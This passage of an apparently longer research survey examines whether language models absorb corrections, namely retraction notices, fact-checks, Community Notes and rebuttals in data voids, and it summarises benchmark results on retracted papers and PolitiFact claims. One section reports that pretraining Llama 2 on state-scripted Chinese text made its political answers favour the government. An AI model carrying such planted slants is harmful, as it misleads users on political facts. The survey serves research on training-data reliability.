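Facts that change over time offer a more natural test. When a new person takes over a public office, old pages still name the predecessor. *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* (2026) reports that a model can have learned the new name and still answer with the old one. According to *ViAdminShift* (2026), that work found that four pretrained models favoured the earlier office-holder in 4.1% to 10.3% of the changes tested, and that adding one line with a date restored the later name in 61% to 81% of those cases. So the models usually favoured the later name, and in some of the failures they had learned it but didn't use it. Rebuttals have a harder task than news of an appointment, which doesn't have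 to compete with people denying that it happened.

Models also retain some trace of when they learned things. Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025), in *Fresh in memory*, fine-tuned a small Llama model on six sets of facts, one after another. A simple classifier applied to the model's internal activity could distinguish subjects in the first set from those in the last with about 90% accuracy. After long further training on all six sets mixed together, accuracy was still about 63%, compared with 50% for guessing. A model could in principle use this signal to favour the newer of two accounts, but the researchers did not test whether it does.

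Developers usually shuffle web pages for pretraining, so a model may process a 2024 retraction before the 2020 study it retracts. Training order is more likely to matter when a developer updates an existing model with newer text.

### Larger models

The evidence is mixed on whether larger models are better at resisting repeated false claims. In *Layer of Truth*, the 7B model had the highest rate of false preferences. Models of every size up to 3.08 billion weights failed to filter out coherent errors in Krestnikov's main comparisons. In *Formality is Favored*, larger models had a stronger preference for newspaper style over social media, which would help or hurt depending on who writes the polished pages.

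Model size made more difference to how far a falsehood spread. In Tian and Rizoiu's city game, training on the falsehood raised the rate of false choices by 14.4 percentage points in a model with half a billion weights, but by only 3.1 points in one with 3 billion. Both models gave the false capital almost every time when asked directly. All of these models are much smaller than the leading commercial ones.

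### Subjects with few reliable pages

For most well-known facts, fact-checks are a small part of a model's protection because many ordinary pages already state the truth. Thousands of them name Paris as the capital of France, for example. On a subject with few reliable pages, called a data void, a rebuttal may be the only accurate page, and the model has learned little else that would make the false claim improbable.

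Some languages are close to being data voids on many subjects. Li, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, searched the FineWeb datasets for pages from news outlets that governments own, fund or heavily influence. These outlets supplied 17.8% of the Uyghur pages, 8.3% of the Turkmen and 7.8% of the Belarusian, but only 1.0% of the Russian and 0.2% of the Chinese. Russia and China publish plenty of state media, but it makes up a small share because those languages have so many other pages.

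The state media category includes independent public broadcasters, and state media is not the same as misinformation. About 59% of the Uyghur state media pages, or roughly a tenth of all the Uyghur text, came from outlets whose editorial line a government controls. State media had a similar share in Norwegian Nynorsk to Belarusian (7.7%), but none of the Nynorsk state media came from controlled outlets. These figures show that a few publishers can shape a model's training data in a language, though whether this does harm depends on who the publishers are.

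A void can also exist within a language that has plenty of text online. *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that 1.64% of the Chinese documents in CulturaX, a large open dataset, matched text that the Chinese state had scripted or curated. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the match rate reached 24%. An average over a whole language can therefore hide a much higher share of such text on the subjects where a government most wants influence.

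The researchers then gave Llama 2 13B additional pretraining on such text. With as few as 6,400 documents, nearly 80% of its answers to political questions in Chinese were more favourable to the government than the original model's. Across 37 countries, they also found that where the press was less free, commercial models gave more favourable answers about the government in the country's own language. This is only a correlation, but it is what one would expect if pages critical of the government were missing from the training text.

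Publishers can widen these gaps by blocking web crawlers. Among the English state media pages in FineWeb, the share from government-controlled outlets rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025. Li, Haider and colleagues attribute the last jump, which began in late 2024, mainly to independent outlets opting out of crawling. Under an older classification of the outlets, the share rose from 33% to 82%. State media remained a tiny part of English text throughout, at 0.19% of pages in 2025, so English readers have many other sources. In a language with few publishers, the same withdrawal could remove most of the independent reporting.

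Rebuttals in one language may not make up for a lack of them in another. In *Layer of Truth*, falsehoods learned in English also reduced correct answers in Russian, but the Russian answers more often matched neither the true nor the false version. Waight and colleagues found that the influence of Chinese state text carried over best to languages with similar writing systems. If corrections carry over the same way, an English fact-check may do little to correct a model's answers in Uyghur.

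Debunking is therefore likely to help least in a data void, where there are few rebuttals and little else to support them. But each new rebuttal can also raise the accurate share of pages more there. With 900 false pages and 100 rebuttals, nine more rebuttals raise that share from 10% to 10.8%, while with nine false pages and one rebuttal, nine more raise it from 10% to 53%. This helps only if crawlers can reach the new pages, filters keep them, and the subject appears often enough for the model to learn anything about it.

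## Do models know which scientific papers have been retracted?

Retracted papers resemble small data voids. A journal publishes one notice that a paper is unreliable, while dozens or hundreds of other papers may keep citing it as sound. In tests, models without web access missed most retractions, even famous ones. Tools that can search the web did better, but not reliably.

### How journals publish a retraction

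A retraction is a journal's declaration that an article is too flawed for readers to rely on its findings. NISO's *Communication of Retractions, Removals, and Expressions of Concern (CREC)* (2024), guidance from a US standards organisation, distinguishes retractions from expressions of concern, which flag possible problems, and from removals, in which the publisher takes down the full text but keeps the article's record.

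Most retracted papers stay online, and the journal publishes a separate retraction notice. Under guidelines from COPE, the Committee on Publication Ethics, the notice should identify the paper, give the reasons for the retraction, be linked to every online version of the paper and be free to read. Many publishers also add "RETRACTED" to the title, put a banner on the web page and stamp a watermark across the PDF. Databases such as PubMed and Retraction Watch, which tracks retractions, then mark the paper as retracted.

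These marks don't reach every copy. MSK Library's *Retractions, AI, and the Risks of Biomedical Misinformation*, a small test by librarians at a New York cancer centre, looked for a breast cancer paper that its journal had retracted in May 2025. The publisher's page had a red banner and PubMed had a red warning, but the research tool SciSpace offered an unmarked PDF, probably a copy it had stored before the retraction. When the librarians asked SciSpace's chatbot whether the article was retracted, it replied that the paper did not discuss this. Elicit, another research tool, had a newer copy whose plain-text version contained the word "RETRACTED" throughout the body, presumably from the watermark, so a watermark can survive text extraction even though a banner may not.

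Publishers add to the confusion. According to NISO, some give a retraction notice the same DOI (permanent identifier) as the paper, and some delete a retracted paper's database record instead of updating it. Other journals retract papers without announcing it. *Predicting retracted research* calls these "stealth" retractions and notes that they leave even the Retraction Watch database incomplete.

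Retractions also come late, typically about 2.4 years after publication, according to the Chinese news report *NASEM敦促学术期刊更快纠正错误* (文, 2026). A critic complained in Retraction Watch's *New COPE retraction guidelines address paper mills, third parties, and more* that notices can take many months to appear even after a journal has decided to retract. In November 2026, *Corrections and Retractions*, a report from the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, called for faster and more consistent notices and recommended that editors finish most reviews of a suspect paper within 12 weeks.

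Before a paper is retracted, other researchers cite it as sound, and many continue afterward. In Gracia's random sample of papers retracted at least two years earlier, 53% had at least one citation from a year or more after the retraction. Only about 5% of citations to retracted papers acknowledge the retraction, according to Bakker (2025) in *NISO’s Communication of Retractions, Removals and Expressions of Concern (CREC) Recommended Practice*.

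McIntosh and Agrawal (2026), in *When Truth Pays the Disinformation Tax*, counted 529 citations to a 2015 immunology paper, 60 of them from after July 2024, when the journal retracted the paper for falsified data. If 5% of those 60 acknowledged the retraction, only three of the 529 citations would mention it. A model that learned about the paper mainly from the papers citing it would have little chance of learning that it was retracted.

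### Reviews that never mentioned a retraction

In September 2024, Thelwall, Lehtisaari and colleagues ran the best-known test of a model on retracted papers, published as *Does ChatGPT Ignore Article Retractions and Other Reliability Concerns?* (2025). They used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model released that July with a knowledge cutoff of October 2023. They chose 217 articles that had drawn heavy attention in the news, on Wikipedia and on social media, reasoning that a model would have had the most chances to learn about these. Journals had retracted most of the articles, and the rest had corrections, expressions of concern or serious public criticism.

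The researchers gave the model each article's title and abstract, along with the guidelines that British assessors use to grade university research from one star to four. They asked it to evaluate each article 30 times, which produced 6,510 reports. They then searched the reports for words such as "retract", "error" and "violation" and read the matches. None of the reports mentioned a retraction, a correction or an error relevant to the concerns about the article. For 73% of the articles, the average grade was between three stars ("internationally excellent") and four ("world leading").

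Another 27 articles averaged less than 2.5 stars. The model mostly gave ordinary reasons, such as weak methods or a lack of novelty. In five cases it described the topic, such as hydroxychloroquine for COVID-19, as controversial, but not the article. The study can't rule out that some knowledge of the retractions lowered these grades without appearing in the model's explanations.

Two more articles got into the test by accident, with retraction notices in place of their abstracts. They averaged 1.01 and 1.13 stars, close to the minimum. The model evidently responded to the notices in its prompts, although it also had no research to assess.

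This result is dated, since it comes from one small model that OpenAI replaced long ago. The model had no web search, and its task included no questions about retraction.

### Asking directly

Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, tested three open-weight models, which anyone can download and run offline, on 161 articles from the same collection. All the articles had been retracted before October 2023, at least nine months before the models' knowledge cutoffs. Thelwall gave the models each article's title and abstract and asked whether it had been retracted and, if so, why.

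OpenAI's GPT OSS 120B recognised 29 of the 161 retractions (18%), Google's Gemma 3 27B recognised 25 (16%) and DeepSeek R1 70B recognised 19 (12%). All three recognised the same 14 articles, and none recognised 125 of the others. If the models had guessed independently at those rates, all three would have recognised the same article less than once on average, so they had learned something about a few retractions in training.

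The models' explanations for the retractions were usually vague and at least partly wrong, and the models often named the wrong journal. For a famous paper claiming superconductivity near room temperature, Gemma cited data fabrication and doubts about reproducibility. The retraction notice concerned where the materials came from, how the researchers had made and processed their measurements, and whether the electrical resistance data were reliable.

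When a model wrongly answered "no", it often explained that the text provided gave no sign of a retraction. It seems to have looked for a notice in the prompt instead of drawing on what it had learned. The instruction to answer "from its title and abstract" may have encouraged this, and a different prompt might have elicited more of what the models had learned.

Thelwall also checked for false alarms, using 34,070 articles from eight journals that had not been retracted. Prompts with the full text produced 55 false reports of a retraction, and prompts with only the title and abstract produced 28, each out of about 49,000 usable answers (roughly 0.1% and 0.06%). About half of the full-text replies were unusable because they gave no answer or did not follow the required format. Some of the false alarms included an elaborate invented retraction notice. According to one, a mathematics article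 had copied text, equations and figures from earlier papers, and a different journal had retracted it.

These false alarms probably had little to do with flaws in the articles. When Thelwall asked the models to look for clear errors of method, Gemma reported some in at least 97% of the articles it judged from each journal. A model that reports errors in nearly every article can't identify retracted papers by reading them.

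These models answered "yes" over a hundred times more often for retracted papers than for the others, so a "yes" was informative. But the comparison probably overstates how well they recognize retractions. The retracted articles were famous and the others were mostly ordinary, so a model could have scored well by answering "yes" when the topic was notorious.

*AI unreliable in identifying retracted research papers, says study* (Retraction Watch, 2025) describes a fairer comparison, in which Konradin Metze and colleagues tested 21 chatbots on a list of 132 publications. Fifty were retracted papers by Joachim Boldt, a German researcher who has the most retractions in Retraction Watch's ranking. Another 50 were papers by Boldt that had not been retracted, and the rest were by other researchers named J. Boldt.

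On average, the chatbots found fewer than half of the retracted papers. They also wrongly flagged almost 18% of Boldt's valid papers, compared with about 4.5% of the other researchers' valid papers. The difference suggests that the chatbots were responding partly to Boldt's reputation rather than to each paper's status. In a repeat test of seven of the chatbots three months later, some answers had changed to hedges, such as that a paper was "worth double-checking".

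### Tools that can look a paper up

A tool that searches the web or a database doesn't have to remember a retraction, because it can find the notice when someone asks. In *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature* (May 2026), Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues tested nine free tools between June and September 2025. They used the ten most cited retracted articles and five that journals had retracted shortly before the test. These 15 included the French hydroxychloroquine study.

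The researchers asked each tool five questions per article and asked each question twice. They requested an overview of the topic, a list of relevant articles and a summary of the retracted paper, then asked whether the paper had been retracted and why.

| Tool | Articles with all five answers correct (of 15) | Articles included in overviews without a warning (of 15) | Questions where the repeat changed the rating (of 75) |
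|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 5 | 8 | 3 | 5 |
| Claude | 7 | 6 | 12 |
| ChatGPT 4 | 6 | 3 | 2 |
| Gemini | 6 | 3 | 12 |
| Perplexity | 5 | 6 | 17 |
| Microsoft Copilot | 4 | 2 | 8 |
| SciSpace | 0 | 8 | 7 |
| ScienceOS | 0 | 6 | 8 |
| Consensus | 0 | 6 | 19 |

The three tools with no fully correct results are the ones built for research. Labenbacher and colleagues suggest that such tools may rely on their own databases, which don't regularly take in updates from services like PubMed. A tool got credit for an article only if all five of its answers were correct, so these three may still have recognised some retractions. The researchers also marked an answer as wrong if it called a paper "heavily criticized" without stating that it was retracted.

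The scoring was generous in other ways. An overview that simply left out the retracted paper counted as correct, so a tool could pass by failing to find it. The researchers asked the direct questions only about retracted papers, so the test can't show how often a tool would wrongly call a sound paper retracted. Some articles came without keywords, so the researchers had ChatGPT 4 generate the search keywords, which may have helped the ChatGPT models. The test used only 15 articles, 13 of them medical, so small differences between tools mean little.

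In an earlier test, ChatGPT sometimes mentioned retractions without being asked. Yao, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *AI misuse of retracted literature*, gave three chatbots the conclusions of 93 retracted stem cell papers and asked which study had reached each one. ChatGPT-4o based 74 of its answers on retracted papers, and in 46 or 47 of them (the paper gives both figures) it noted the retraction and advised caution. Grok 3 based 69 answers on retracted papers and did the same in 32 of them. DeepSeek-v3 identified only one of the papers and invented references in 82 of its 93 answers.

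ChatGPT-4o performed very differently from GPT-4o-mini, which did not mention the retractions, but the tests differed in more than the model. Yao and colleagues asked for a particular study, which could prompt a chatbot to look up that study's record. They also found their papers by searching PubMed for titles containing "retracted" or "retraction", so the retractions in their sample were unusually clearly labeled.

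A "RETRACTED" label in a paper's title seems to matter a good deal. In *How should academic retrieval augmented generation (RAG) systems handle retracted works? (II)*, the librarian Aaron Tay describes trying several academic search tools on two retracted papers from 2020, one famous and one obscure. The tool Undermind missed the famous paper's retraction but reported the obscure one's, because its records had "RETRACTED" only in the obscure paper's title.

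Ai2 Scholar QA, by contrast, explained the famous retraction, perhaps because other papers had discussed it, but summarised the obscure paper without a warning. OpenAI's and Google's "deep research" tools, which search the general web, flagged both retractions. For the obscure paper, they found a post on Retraction Watch's blog.

Tay found that scite's assistant could retrieve a paper and summarise it without mentioning its retraction, even though scite's own search page labelled the paper as retracted. In October 2026, McIntosh and Agrawal asked ChatGPT for trustworthy research on soy labels and taste, and it recommended a paper that the journal had retracted in 2017. For a question about immunology, it recommended the 2015 paper with 529 citations. These are two selected examples, so they show that the problem persists but not how common it is.

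### Why a model might not mention a retraction

A model may fail to mention a paper's retraction for at least four reasons. The journal may have retracted the paper after the model's knowledge cutoff, or the notice may be missing from the training data. The model may have trained on the notice without learning to connect it with the paper. Or it may have learned of the retraction but mention it only when asked. The tests differ in how well they can distinguish these causes.

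| Test | Retracted after the cutoff | Notice missing, or present but not learned | Known but not volunteered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thelwall and colleagues: quality reviews | Explains very few cases | Cannot separate these | Possible, because nobody asked |
| Thelwall: direct question, no web access | Ruled out | Cannot separate these | Less likely, because the prompt asked |
| Gracia: search of a training dataset | Not tested | Finds missing notices, but tests no model on them | Not tested |
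| Labenbacher and colleagues: nine tools | Possible for the five recent retractions, unless the tool searched | Cannot separate these, or tell them from a failed search | Partly testable, because they also asked directly |

Timing explains little in the first two tests, because only eight of the 217 articles drew their first serious criticism after GPT-4o-mini's cutoff. It probably matters more in everyday use, because the typical delay is 2.4 years. Many papers published shortly before a model's cutoff will look sound throughout its training data and be discredited later.

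It is harder to judge how often the notice was missing. Thelwall and colleagues think the model had probably encountered these retractions, since they are on the public web. That is a reasonable assumption for famous cases, which newspapers also covered. It is much less safe for obscure papers, because many corrections are lost before they reach the training text, and Gracia rarely found any mention of a retraction in a large scientific dataset.

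For the famous papers, the more likely problem is that models don't connect the retraction to the paper. Thelwall suggests that models may not retain the retraction, or may store it in a way that a title and abstract rarely retrieve. News reports tend to identify a paper by its subject and authors, but Thelwall's prompts left out the authors. A model could have learned that a well-known claim about superconductors was discredited without learning the title of the paper that made it. This would also explain why the model's reasons were so general.

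Tay provides the clearest evidence that a model can have information about a retraction and not mention it, though only when the information is in the prompt. He uploaded a PDF with "RETRACTED" stamped across its pages to several chatbots, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and asked for a summary. They summarised it without a warning. He reports that chatbots often don't mention the stamp unless the user asks whether the paper is retracted. The same may happen with a retraction that a model learned about in training, but testing this would require requesting a summary and asking about the paper's status in separate conversations, with web search switched off.

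A researcher would need to see a model's training data to tell whether a retraction notice was missing from it or the model failed to learn the notice. This is possible for the OLMo models, whose training data are public and include the collection of papers that Gracia searched. The researcher could sort retracted papers by whether the retraction appears in the data, then ask the model about both groups. Nobody seems to have published such a test.

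### A retracted paper can still be right

A model could recognise every retraction and still be unable to identify which findings are false, because journals retract some papers for reasons unrelated to the result. Gracia tallied the reasons that the Retraction Watch database gives for 12,651 retracted papers, many of which had more than one. Errors or unreliable results applied to 27% of the papers, and fake papers from commercial "paper mills" or manipulated peer review to 22%. Plagiarism applied to 11% and duplicate publication to 10%. A plagiarised finding may be as sound as the original, and a journal may retract a duplicate paper without finding fault with the first copy.

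Thelwall and colleagues separately tested whether GPT-4o-mini would endorse the retracted articles' findings. They extracted 61 claims from the articles, leaving out articles retracted only for duplication or ethical violations. They asked the model ten times whether each claim was true, without mentioning the article. The model called the claim true or probably true in 43.8% of the 610 answers, consistent with research in 9.5%, and partly true in 13.0%, about two-thirds in total. It called the claim plainly false in 1.1%, and in most of the remaining answers described it as unproven, unsupported or disputed.

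A retraction usually means that the paper no longer supports its claim, not that the claim is false, so the two-thirds figure is not an error rate. The researchers could confirm that one claim the model endorsed was false. The claim, that a particular species was the earliest known cheetah, rested on a forged fossil, and the journal had retracted the article in 2012, more than a decade before the test.

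The model could also express doubt about a claim without showing any knowledge of the retraction. It expressed doubt in all ten answers for five of the claims, three of which were about COVID-19 (ivermectin, face masks or vaccination). Thelwall and colleagues suggest that it had trained on a lot of text about these subjects or that OpenAI had added safeguards for them. Similarly, a model can learn from the randomised trials that hydroxychloroquine does not cure COVID-19, even if its training data does not include the retraction of the French study.

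## Do models make use of fact-checks and Community Notes?

A fact-check should be easier for a model to learn from than a retraction notice, because fact-checkers explain in ordinary prose what is wrong with a claim, and several often cover the same claim. Yet models seldom reproduce fact-checkers' ratings when they rate claims from memory. They do so far more often when they can read the fact-check while they answer. It is harder to establish how much models learned from fact-checks in training, and there is even less evidence about Community Notes and platform labels.

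### Fifteen models and PolitiFact's six ratings

In *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2025) tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google, Meta and DeepSeek on 6,137 claims that PolitiFact had checked between 2007 and October 2024. PolitiFact rates claims as true, mostly true, half true, mostly false, false or "pants on fire", which means both false and ridiculous. The researchers gave each model a claim and the name of whoever made it, and asked the model to choose one of the six ratings or answer "not enough information".

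The main score was macro F1. For the rating "half true", for example, precision is the share of the model's "half true" answers that match PolitiFact's rating. Recall is the share of PolitiFact's "half true" claims that the model also rated "half true". F1 combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores for the six ratings, so rare ratings count as much as common ones. PolitiFact rated 1,931 of these claims "false". A model that always answered "false" would agree with PolitiFact 31% of the time, but its macro F1 would be only 0.08, because its F1 would be 0.48 for "false" and zero for the other five ratings.

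Given only the claim, the nine standard models had macro F1 scores between 0.14 and 0.32. GPT-4o agreed with PolitiFact on 27% of the claims, fewer than if it had answered "false" every time. The table shows some of the F1 scores.

| Model | Claim only | With web search | With six PolitiFact summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.26 | 0.76 | 0.90 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.23 | 0.57 | 0.89 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.32 | 0.27 | 0.88 |
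| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.25 | Not tested | 0.89 |
| o1 | 0.38 | Not tested | 0.91 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.14 | Not tested | 0.38 |

Reasoning made little difference. Of the four models that reason at length before answering, three scored higher than the standard models the researchers compared them with, by 0.06 on average, and one scored slightly lower. OpenAI's o1 had the highest score of any model working from memory, at 0.38.

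Web search helped OpenAI's models a good deal but didn't help Google's. The search version of GPT-4o included a link in 64% of its answers, and 46% of its answers linked to PolitiFact's own article on the claim. For GPT-4o mini, the figures were 63% and 44%. GPT-4o with search rated 77% of the claims correctly, so it got at least 31% of the claims right without citing PolitiFact's article, though it may have read the article. Gemini 2.0 Flash included a link in only 14 of its 6,137 answers, and none led to the matching article. DeVerna and colleagues think Gemini had trouble finding useful sources.

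For the last condition, the researchers had GPT-3.5 summarise about 24,000 PolitiFact articles. Their software gave each model the three, six or nine summaries most similar to the claim. When it gave six, the right article's summary was among them 98% of the time. Most models scored between 0.8 and 0.9 in this condition, and GPT-4o with both search and summaries reached 0.92. The smallest model, Llama 3.2 3B, never scored above 0.44, even though the right summary was nearly always in its prompt.

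### Knowing that a claim is false without matching the rating

The models may have learned from PolitiFact's 18 years of fact-checks despite their low scores from memory. A model may know that a claim is untrue and still miss the exact rating, since the line between "false" and "pants on fire" is a matter of editorial judgement. Even with search and summaries, GPT-4o recognised only 64% of the "pants on fire" claims, but it seems to have rated most of the rest "false", so a user would still have learned not to believe those claims.

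Models score higher when the ratings are coarser. DeVerna and colleagues cite earlier work in which an OpenAI model was nearly 70% accurate when it only had to choose between true and false. On the six-point scale, its accuracy ranged from 10% to 47%, depending on the rating. *The Perils & Promises of Fact-checking with Large Language Models* (2023) reports a similar gap for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Both were right about more than 90% of the "pants on fire" claims but did extremely badly at choosing the exact category.

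High scores on true-or-false tests can mislead in the other direction, because fact-checkers mostly check claims that turn out to be false. Many publish their verdicts in ClaimReview, a standard format that search engines and platforms can read. *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (2026) analysed 214,646 claims from a ClaimReview database and classed 76.3% as false, 4.3% as true and the rest as unclear. If a test used these claims but left out the unclear ones, a model could score almost 95% by calling everything false.

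The scores of about 0.9 also need careful interpretation, because each summary ended with PolitiFact's verdict on the claim. A model only had to pick out the right summary and copy the rating. This is good evidence that models accept a fact-check placed in front of them, but it is much less informative about whether they could have weighed the evidence themselves.

DeVerna and colleagues also did not establish which fact-checks were in each model's training data, but they found that scores were roughly stable across the years in which PolitiFact published its articles. GPT-4o's knowledge cutoff was October 2023, so it cannot have trained on the last year of these articles. If it had relied on remembered fact-checks, its score should have fallen for that year. But its scores from memory were already so low that a fall would be hard to see.

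### Claims from before and after the cutoff

Two other groups have compared older and newer claims more directly, with conflicting results. Yang, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *RealFactBench*, tested seven models on claims from before 2024 and from 2025. Saju, Bleier and colleagues (2025), in *Facts are Harder Than Opinions*, used 61,514 claims in 30 languages and divided them at each model's own cutoff, where they knew it. Both groups asked the models to judge each claim true or false and let them decline.

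*VeriTaS* (Rothermel, Kornmann and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 2,500 claims spread evenly over the 25 quarters from early 2020 to early 2026. The models rated each claim from −1 (false or misleading) to +1 (sound), with 0 for complete uncertainty. They were scored by mean squared error, which is the average squared distance between their ratings and the fact-checkers' verdicts on the same scale. A model that always answered 0 would have an error of at most 1, while one that always confidently gave the opposite of the right verdict would have an error of 4.

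| Test, all without web search | Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues, macro F1 (higher is better) | GPT-4o | 0.70 | 0.49 |
| | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.73 | 0.64 |
| Saju and colleagues, accuracy (higher is better) | GPT-4o | 72.6% | 80.5% |
| | Llama 3.1 8B | 63.3% | 68.6% |
| Rothermel and colleagues, squared error (lower is better) | Gemini 3.1 Pro | About 0.3 | Over 0.7 |
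| | Average of all models | About 0.6 | Over 0.8 |

Earlier studies are inconclusive. *The Perils & Promises* found no sudden drop after the cutoff for GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. *Evaluating open-source Large Language Models for automated fact-checking* (2025) found a decline only for true claims, according to a later review.

The improvement Saju and colleagues found probably does not mean that models judge unfamiliar claims better. GPT-4o gave no verdict on 43% of all claims, and the accuracy figures cover only the claims it judged. If it gave no verdict on the newer claims it had the least information about, its accuracy on the rest could rise. In the test by Yang and colleagues, GPT-4o answered "unknown" for 7.5% of older claims and 29% of newer ones.

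Saju and colleagues offer other explanations. OpenAI may have trained its models further on material from after the official cutoff, and a new claim can be about an older event. The models may also have judged claims partly by their wording. GPT-4o correctly judged 79% of claims phrased as opinions but only 65% of those phrased as facts, which is odd if it was mainly recalling evidence.

*VeriTaS* has the most convincing results of the three, partly because Rothermel and colleagues balanced true and false claims. Hardly any fact-checked claims are true, so they had language models rewrite false claims into accurate ones until each quarter had equal numbers of both. This meant a model could not do well just by calling everything false. Every model they tested did worse on claims from after its cutoff, and this also held for claims without images or videos.

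Rothermel and colleagues take this as strong evidence that models partly remember claims and verdicts from before their cutoffs. But models lack both the news and the fact-checks published after their cutoffs. A model with no training data on the events of early 2026 would do worse on claims about them even if it had never learned anything from fact-checkers. The drop therefore shows that training on data from the relevant period helps, but it doesn't show which pages helped.

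### Judging a claim with no fact-check to remember

Models can also be right about claims that nobody had checked when their training data ended. Rothermel and colleagues ran a separate test on 1,000 claims from the first quarter of 2026, after the cutoff of every model they used. Without web search, Gemini 3.1 Pro correctly sorted 81% of the claims into three groups (sound, uncertain, or false and misleading), and GPT-5.2 correctly sorted 42%.

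Gemini succeeded partly because it tended to judge claims false. Its squared error was 0.05 on the false and misleading claims but 1.21 on the sound ones, so it was apparently calling many accurate claims false. Some claims can also be judged with little more than common sense, as *Real-time Factuality Assessment from Adversarial Feedback* (2024) points out about PolitiFact claims from 2024 that were newer than the models it tested.

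Older facts can be enough as well. He, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Novel Claim or Déjà Vu?*, collected 901 English-language claims published in the last three months of 2025. They asked six models to write a fact-check of each one from memory. Another model then extracted the separate pieces of evidence from this article and from the professional fact-checker's. A program paired the pieces one to one so as to make the total similarity as high as possible, and divided that total by the number of pieces in the professional article:

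score = (total similarity of the best pairing) / (pieces of evidence in the professional fact-check)

Dividing by that number means a model loses points for evidence it leaves out and gains nothing by writing a longer article. The researchers measured similarity in three ways and counted a claim only if it passed the threshold on all three. Between 17% and 29% of the claims passed, depending on the model.

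One claim was that Barron Trump had announced a run for the US Senate in 2028. Professional fact-checkers pointed out that he would be too young, since he was born in March 2006 and senators must be at least 30. A model gave the same two facts and reached the same conclusion. It could do this without a fact-check, because his date of birth and the US Constitution's age requirement appear on many other web pages.

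A later training cutoff did not obviously help. GPT-4o mini, with a cutoff in October 2023, passed the thresholds on 23% of the claims, while GPT-5.2, with a cutoff in August 2025, passed them on 17%. If the score depended mainly on training on recent fact-checks, one would expect the reverse. The measure is rough, though. The two similarity measures that compare meaning agreed 76% and 82% of the time with two people trained in journalism or fact-checking, who judged a sample of the claims.

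He and colleagues also scored the models on a set of older claims, all from October 2020 or earlier. On the two measures of meaning, average similarity was 6 to 11 percentage points higher than for the claims from late 2025. The models had probably trained on fact-checks of those older claims, but also on years of other writing about the same events.

None of these studies isolated what fact-checks contribute. To do that, a researcher would have to train otherwise identical models with and without fact-checks, or find claims that had received similar news coverage and compare those whose fact-checks were in the training data with those whose fact-checks were not.

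### Community Notes and platform labels as training data

Community Notes appear mainly under the posts they correct, where a crawler may or may not be able to access them, and in files that X publishes for anyone to download. The files contain the text of the notes and contributors' ratings, but they identify each post by its number and do not include its text. Training a model on these files would give it many corrections without the claims they correct, and a note that begins "this video is from 2019" teaches a model very little by itself.

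AI researchers have shown interest in the public Community Notes data, but not mainly as a source of facts. *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025) proposes using the notes, ratings and feedback to develop new methods of post-training, the stage that follows pretraining. The aim is to train models to write better notes, judged by whether people with different views find them helpful. The paper presents this as a research agenda and does not report that a company has done it.

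*Beyond the Crowd* (2025) trained a model to predict whether people had rated a note helpful. The researchers used 3,713 pairs of health-related posts and notes, setting 1,000 aside for evaluation. The loss covered only the final "yes" or "no", so training rewarded the model for predicting the rating but not the text of the notes. The model may still have learned some medical facts, but the training did not require it to, and the researchers did not test whether it had.

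Language models now also write notes. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (2026) describes a system that lets AI programs propose notes on X to cover more posts. It cites an article headlined "8 AI bots now write 50% of X's Community Notes". If that is right, a developer who trains on recent notes will train partly on other models' output, which may repeat those models' mistakes, though more notes would still mean more corrected posts.

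Delay matters less for training than for readers, because a crawler that visits a month after the post can still save both the post and a late note. The crawler misses the note only if it visits before the note appears, or after the note has lost its "helpful" status and been hidden.

How all this affects a model is an open question. A direct test would train matched models on the same false posts, with and without their notes, then ask the models about the claims without showing the notes. Neither of the papers on training with notes includes such a test, and it isn't clear that anyone has run one. The closest evidence comes from the experiments on synthetic documents, where notices did little against plausible claims. Unlike those notices, a good note gives the correct information and a source, which should help. But it comes after the post, which may weaken its effect.

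Platform labels are less useful as training text because a label such as "false information" is only a few words long, and the reasons for it are usually in a fact-check on another site. The labelled post can also be hard to obtain. Rothermel and colleagues tried to download the original posts behind about 199,000 fact-checks and got nothing usable for 53% of them, though this figure includes some videos that were too long for their purposes. Of the originals they did obtain, 38% came from Facebook and 21% from X. Researchers looking for specific posts often cannot retrieve them, so a general web crawler is unlikely to save many posts with their labels attached.

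The platforms hold both the posts and the labels. Meta also develops language models, so it could in principle train on the two together, but it is unclear whether it has. There also seems to be no published test of how such labels would affect a model. For now, claims that the labels do or don't protect models rest on analogy with other kinds of warning.

### Reading a fact-check while answering

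The evidence that models use fact-checks is much stronger for those they read when answering than for those in their training data. In the PolitiFact test, GPT-4o's score rose from 0.26 to 0.90 when its prompt included the summaries. Each summary ended with the verdict, which was nearly always enough for GPT-4o to give the right rating. It could not do this reliably from whatever it had absorbed from fact-checks in training.

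Fact-checks seem to account for much of the benefit of web search. Rothermel and colleagues let models search but excluded any source published after the claim, which ruled out nearly all fact-checks of it. Under this rule, search did not help GPT-4o (its squared error went from 0.83 to 0.84). In DeVerna and colleagues' test, where PolitiFact's articles were available, search raised GPT-4o's score by half a point on a scale from 0 to 1. The two tests used different claims, search tools and scoring, so the comparison is only suggestive.

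Newer models can make better use of ordinary evidence. Under the same rule, search cut squared error from 0.45 to 0.18 for Claude Opus 4.6 and from 0.70 to 0.35 for GPT-5.2. This matters for new claims, since a model often has to answer before any fact-checker has published. DeVerna and colleagues note that most of the claims they tested were already old, and that models may do worse on breaking news.

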